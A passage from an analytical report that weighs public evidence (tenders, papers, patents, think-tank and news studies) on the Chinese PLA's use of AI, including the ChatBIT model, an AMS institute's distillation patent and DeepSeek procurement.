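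Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The authors infer that the PLA is experimenting widely, building prototypes and revising them quickly. That is a reasonable reading of the public requests, because a few months and a small budget are not enough to develop a complete command system, and the requests cover too many subjects to belong to one large programme.

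The inference is weaker for the PLA as a whole. The collection contains no classified documents, and the PLA published these requests partly to reach companies that had not worked with it before. A military would offer such companies small, quick jobs even if it ran its most important AI projects slowly and in secret with its usual suppliers. The requests are also evidence only of what the PLA wanted, since some of these projects may have attracted no suitable bid or produced something that did not work.

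Anyone studying the institute would want to know who published the requests for decision support, since that work is close to its apparent fields, but outsiders cannot find out from the published study. Probasco and colleagues quote from the requests but omit the citations, saying that the documents are sensitive and no longer online. Without a title, date or project number, a reader cannot look for an archived copy or match a request to a later award. The 2020 data are easier to check because CSET released the notices.

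The authors invite readers to write to them about sources. An analyst could ask them for every request that names AMS. The analyst should then search those requests for 系统工程研究院 without the parent body's name, because the Chinese form of that name varies. Even with a full list, this search would miss requests in which the buyer gave only the name of AMS or only a cover number.

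## What individual papers, patents and tenders can prove

Large collections of notices show what the PLA buys, but to learn what one organization is working on, an analyst has to read individual papers, patents and tenders. The analyst checks which organization the authors name as their employer, what task the system is for, what test they report, and whether anyone has adopted the result. Public documents on Chinese military AI usually identify the authors and the task, but they contain less about tests and very little about use by troops, so it is easy to mistake an experiment for a system in service.

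### ChatBIT and its authors

Two accounts of ChatBIT, a Chinese language model for military questions, appeared on 1 November 2024. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024), a China Brief article, credited "researchers from AMS" with developing it from Llama, a family of language models that Meta lets anyone download. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang 2024), a news agency report, described six researchers, some of them at AMS. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Pomfret and Pang quote Cheung as an expert.

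The original paper, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, gives the exact affiliations:

| Authors | Stated employer |
|---|---|
| Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin, Li Yugang | Beijing Institute of Technology |
| Wei Shunping | Minzu University of China |
| Geng Guotong | AMS Military Science Information Research Center |
| Li Weiwei | AMS National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology |

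None of the authors worked at the Systems Engineering Research Institute. Half of them, including the first author, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is probably the "BIT" in the model's name. The only grant listed came from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a city fund for civilian research. The phrase "AMS built it" therefore overstates the academy's part, and crediting the institute would be a mistake. CSET would still count the paper as an AMS paper, because its rule requires only one AMS author.

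Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune (further train) LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. The paper's "LLaMA-13B" is therefore the older and weaker model.

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another model built on LLaMA-13B. They used BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which measure how many words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher on all four, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on scales that normally run to 100. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT's answers were more accurate and reliable, but these scores do not measure accuracy, because an answer can get a name wrong and still share almost every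 word with the reference. Correct answers that use different words also score badly.

Cheung describes an example from the paper that relates more directly to accuracy. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. But the authors chose the example, and Vicuna was more than a year old when the paper appeared. Both 2024 accounts also mention a figure of roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, which was a claim about Vicuna rather than a result of this test.

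Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized" and broke the company's rules, which banned military uses and espionage. Meta had few ways to enforce those rules once anyone could download the models. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president for AI research, doubted that ChatBIT could do much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) used to train most models. This comparison is a little unfair, since ChatBIT was fine-tuned from a model already trained on a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Meta also had an interest in playing ChatBIT down.

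Neither account contains evidence that anyone in the PLA used ChatBIT. According to Cheung, the authors thought it was ready for military question-answering and operational support. Pomfret and Pang found no statement on whether it had entered service, and they quote the authors' plan to explore planning, simulation training and command decisions "in the future". Yet *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national language models, states that ChatBIT "has been utilized" for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. The survey gives no new evidence that ChatBIT had moved from experiment to use.

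### Recorded Future's graded findings

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a broader study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, does name the institute. The company gathered PLA articles, research papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity on generative AI in military intelligence. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes language models such as ChatBIT.

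Haver found that the PLA had designed ways to use such models for intelligence work and was probably beginning to buy them. PLA researchers hoped the models would collect, translate and summarize material faster, and help commanders make decisions. They also worried about invented facts, forged documents planted by foreign intelligence services and a shortage of suitable training data. In February 2024, researchers at the AMS Military Science Information Research Center warned that flawed models in command systems could have catastrophic consequences.

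Recorded Future bases its probability terms on Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analysis, in which "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Haver states without qualification that the PLA designed the methods, because the patent applications are direct evidence of that. She considers it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tools, but only "likely" that they bought generative AI for such tools. She leaves open how widely the PLA will use it and how well it will work.

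The directive separates the probability of an event from an analyst's confidence in the evidence, which depends on the quality and number of sources. Recorded Future applies both standards, but Haver's key findings use only the probability terms. Because the evidence behind each "likely" varies a good deal, readers have to look it up. The judgment that the PLA likely uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence is based on the claims of one contractor, TRS. The judgment about purchases is based on three procurement projects, and Haver classed another fifteen as plausible but unconfirmed. None of the three is attributed to the institute, and in one of them Haver could not tell whether the buyer belonged to the PLA or the defence industry.

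Haver does not assess whether the technical claims are true and warns that people who develop or sell these tools have reason to exaggerate. The warning also applies to the patent applications, because they all describe what a method should achieve.

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use of language models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Institute | Turning online political and economic news into datasets for strategic analysis |
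| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summarizing open-source intelligence |
| September 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Extracting events from text |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite imagery |
| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state arms maker Norinco | Supporting every stage of intelligence work |
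| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites |

Norinco's proposal is the most elaborate. Its researchers suggested fine-tuning a Chinese model on material from public sources, spies, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and enemy equipment, with military specialists checking part of the training data. This is a detailed design, but Haver cites no evidence that Norinco completed the system.

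Three parts of AMS applied for patents on handling public text within about six months. Haver attributes each application to a single unit, so the units seem more likely to have worked in parallel than together, though they may have coordinated in ways that patents do not record. Several documents by the same person at the same unit are much better evidence of a continuing project than a single paper, and this evidence is strongest for the Military Science Information Research Center. Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT authors, is also the first-named inventor on the centre's December application and the first author of an August 2024 article on AI in intelligence research.

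### The institute's own application

These Western studies cite only one AI patent or paper under the Systems Engineering Research Institute's own name, a patent application dated 27 September 2024 for a method of summarizing information through "large language model distillation". They include none from 2025 or 2026. Haver covers the application in only one row of a table, but gives the institute's Chinese name and identifies it as part of AMS, so confusion with the Air Force's similarly named body is unlikely.

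Distillation usually works by having a large model produce answers, such as summaries of thousands of news reports, and training a much smaller model to imitate them. The small model is cheaper and faster to run, and it can run on a closed network, which would suit a military that cannot send its documents to a foreign company. The institute claims that its combination of large and lightweight models would produce good summaries quickly and at low cost, but Haver reports no test results for it.

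A model's name in a patent is weak evidence that the applicant used it. The application refers to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Chinese models from Baidu, Alibaba and others. Google DeepMind never released three of these models (Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow), so the institute almost certainly did not run them, and at least part of the list must be a survey of well-known models.

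The application is good evidence that people connected with the institute were working on language models by September 2024. Its subject lies outside the apparent fields of the institute's two known laboratories, so an analyst who searched only for those fields would have missed it. The first-named inventor, Zhang Hongguang, is the best lead so far to an AI researcher there. Chinese patents do not list inventors' employers, though, so a paper under Zhang's name with the institute's full Chinese affiliation would be a useful check.

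A patent application is stronger evidence of the institute's involvement than an affiliation on a paper. A scientist can add an employer's name to a paper about a side interest, whereas here the institute itself is the applicant and would own the patent. Somebody there presumably approved the filing, but the institute's approval does not make the method an official project of AMS or the PLA. The application also does not show who paid for the work, how much they spent or whether the staff built more than a trial version.

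A granted patent would add little on these points, because examiners judge whether an invention is new and inventive enough, not whether an army uses it. To show use, an analyst would need evidence from outside the research team, such as a contract to install the software, a manual for its operators, or a report from a unit that had used it. A sensible next step is to search Chinese patents for the institute's full Chinese name as applicant and for Zhang as inventor, then look for the same method in later tenders.

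### DeepSeek in PLA tenders

Tenders are more direct evidence of use than patents. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of notices seeking tools based on DeepSeek's models on a PLA procurement platform over six months. The platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a very small share, but the study covered only public notices.

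Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, whose computers mainly use Huawei processors. All of its contracts with the PLA and other defence buyers were for AI hardware. Such purchases show that the buyers wanted machines that could run AI models, but not what they used them for.

Cheung and Lau also read papers by PLA and defence-industry researchers, who disagreed about DeepSeek. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claimed that DeepSeek's design used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems, with equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training energy, so they cannot have compared it with a measured figure. Experts at an army artillery academy thought that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and that its V3 model sometimes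 recommended overly aggressive targeting.

The text of the study names several PLA and defence-industry bodies, but neither the institute nor any other part of AMS. The Jamestown Foundation gave the study to Reuters before publication, and Reuters did its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen, or establish whether all the products had been built.

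Reuters's dozen tenders support the main finding that PLA buyers were asking for DeepSeek, but not the full count. By late May 2025, Haver had also seen more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military and defence-industry procurement documents, though that total includes some documents more than once. She judged it very likely that the PLA had adopted the models rapidly, but the documents did not show whether it used them for intelligence.

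In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. Researchers at Xian Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this either. Even if the timing is right, it doesn't show whether the system picked good plans.

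Evidence of delivery or use exists for some Chinese systems, but it tends to come from the seller. Haver notes that TRS, in its 2024 annual report, listed the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology among the customers for its open-source intelligence model. That is better evidence of a sale than a tender would be, though TRS also wants to impress investors. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a Norinco system that took part in a PLA exercise, sending out drones, tracking targets and planning strikes. According to Norinco's video at the Zhuhai air show, nearly everything except the order to fire was automatic. The exercise is a sign of military interest, but the account of how well the system worked comes from its manufacturer. No comparable evidence of delivery or use is known for the institute's summarizing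 method.

### Civilian systems as a proxy

In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, argues that outsiders lack the systematic, reliable information needed to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. She suggests that analysts could instead treat Chinese civilian organizations' successful adoption of AI systems for related kinds of decision-making as a rough measure of the PLA's likely progress towards AI-assisted command.

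Civilian AI systems can provide some evidence about military ones, because they are easier to observe and the PLA draws on civilian companies. For example, a large Chinese city might let AI assign ambulances, fire crews and police during a flood. That task resembles military command in some ways, since the system must direct many units quickly with incomplete information. Success would suggest that Chinese engineers could build the basic software, while repeated failure would be a reason to doubt claims about a much harder military version.

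But a city responding to a flood does not face an enemy that jams radios, sends false reports or attacks the control room. A city can also learn from thousands of real emergencies, while the PLA lacks combat data. Nouwens lists untrustworthy data, political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of talent among the obstacles to AI-assisted command. A civilian success might solve none of these for the PLA. Judging the PLA by civilian systems could also underestimate it, if it had secretly built something that no civilian organization needed.

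Cheung and Lau report that Chinese public bodies and companies deployed DeepSeek's models widely during 2025, but they described the overall adoption they studied in the military and police as "nascent". Much civilian use of language models is ordinary office work, so an analyst using Nouwens's measure would have to count only systems that make or recommend operational decisions. Even that count would cover the PLA as a whole. Every part of AMS can use the same civilian technology, so its success outside the military cannot show whether the Systems Engineering Research Institute has used it.
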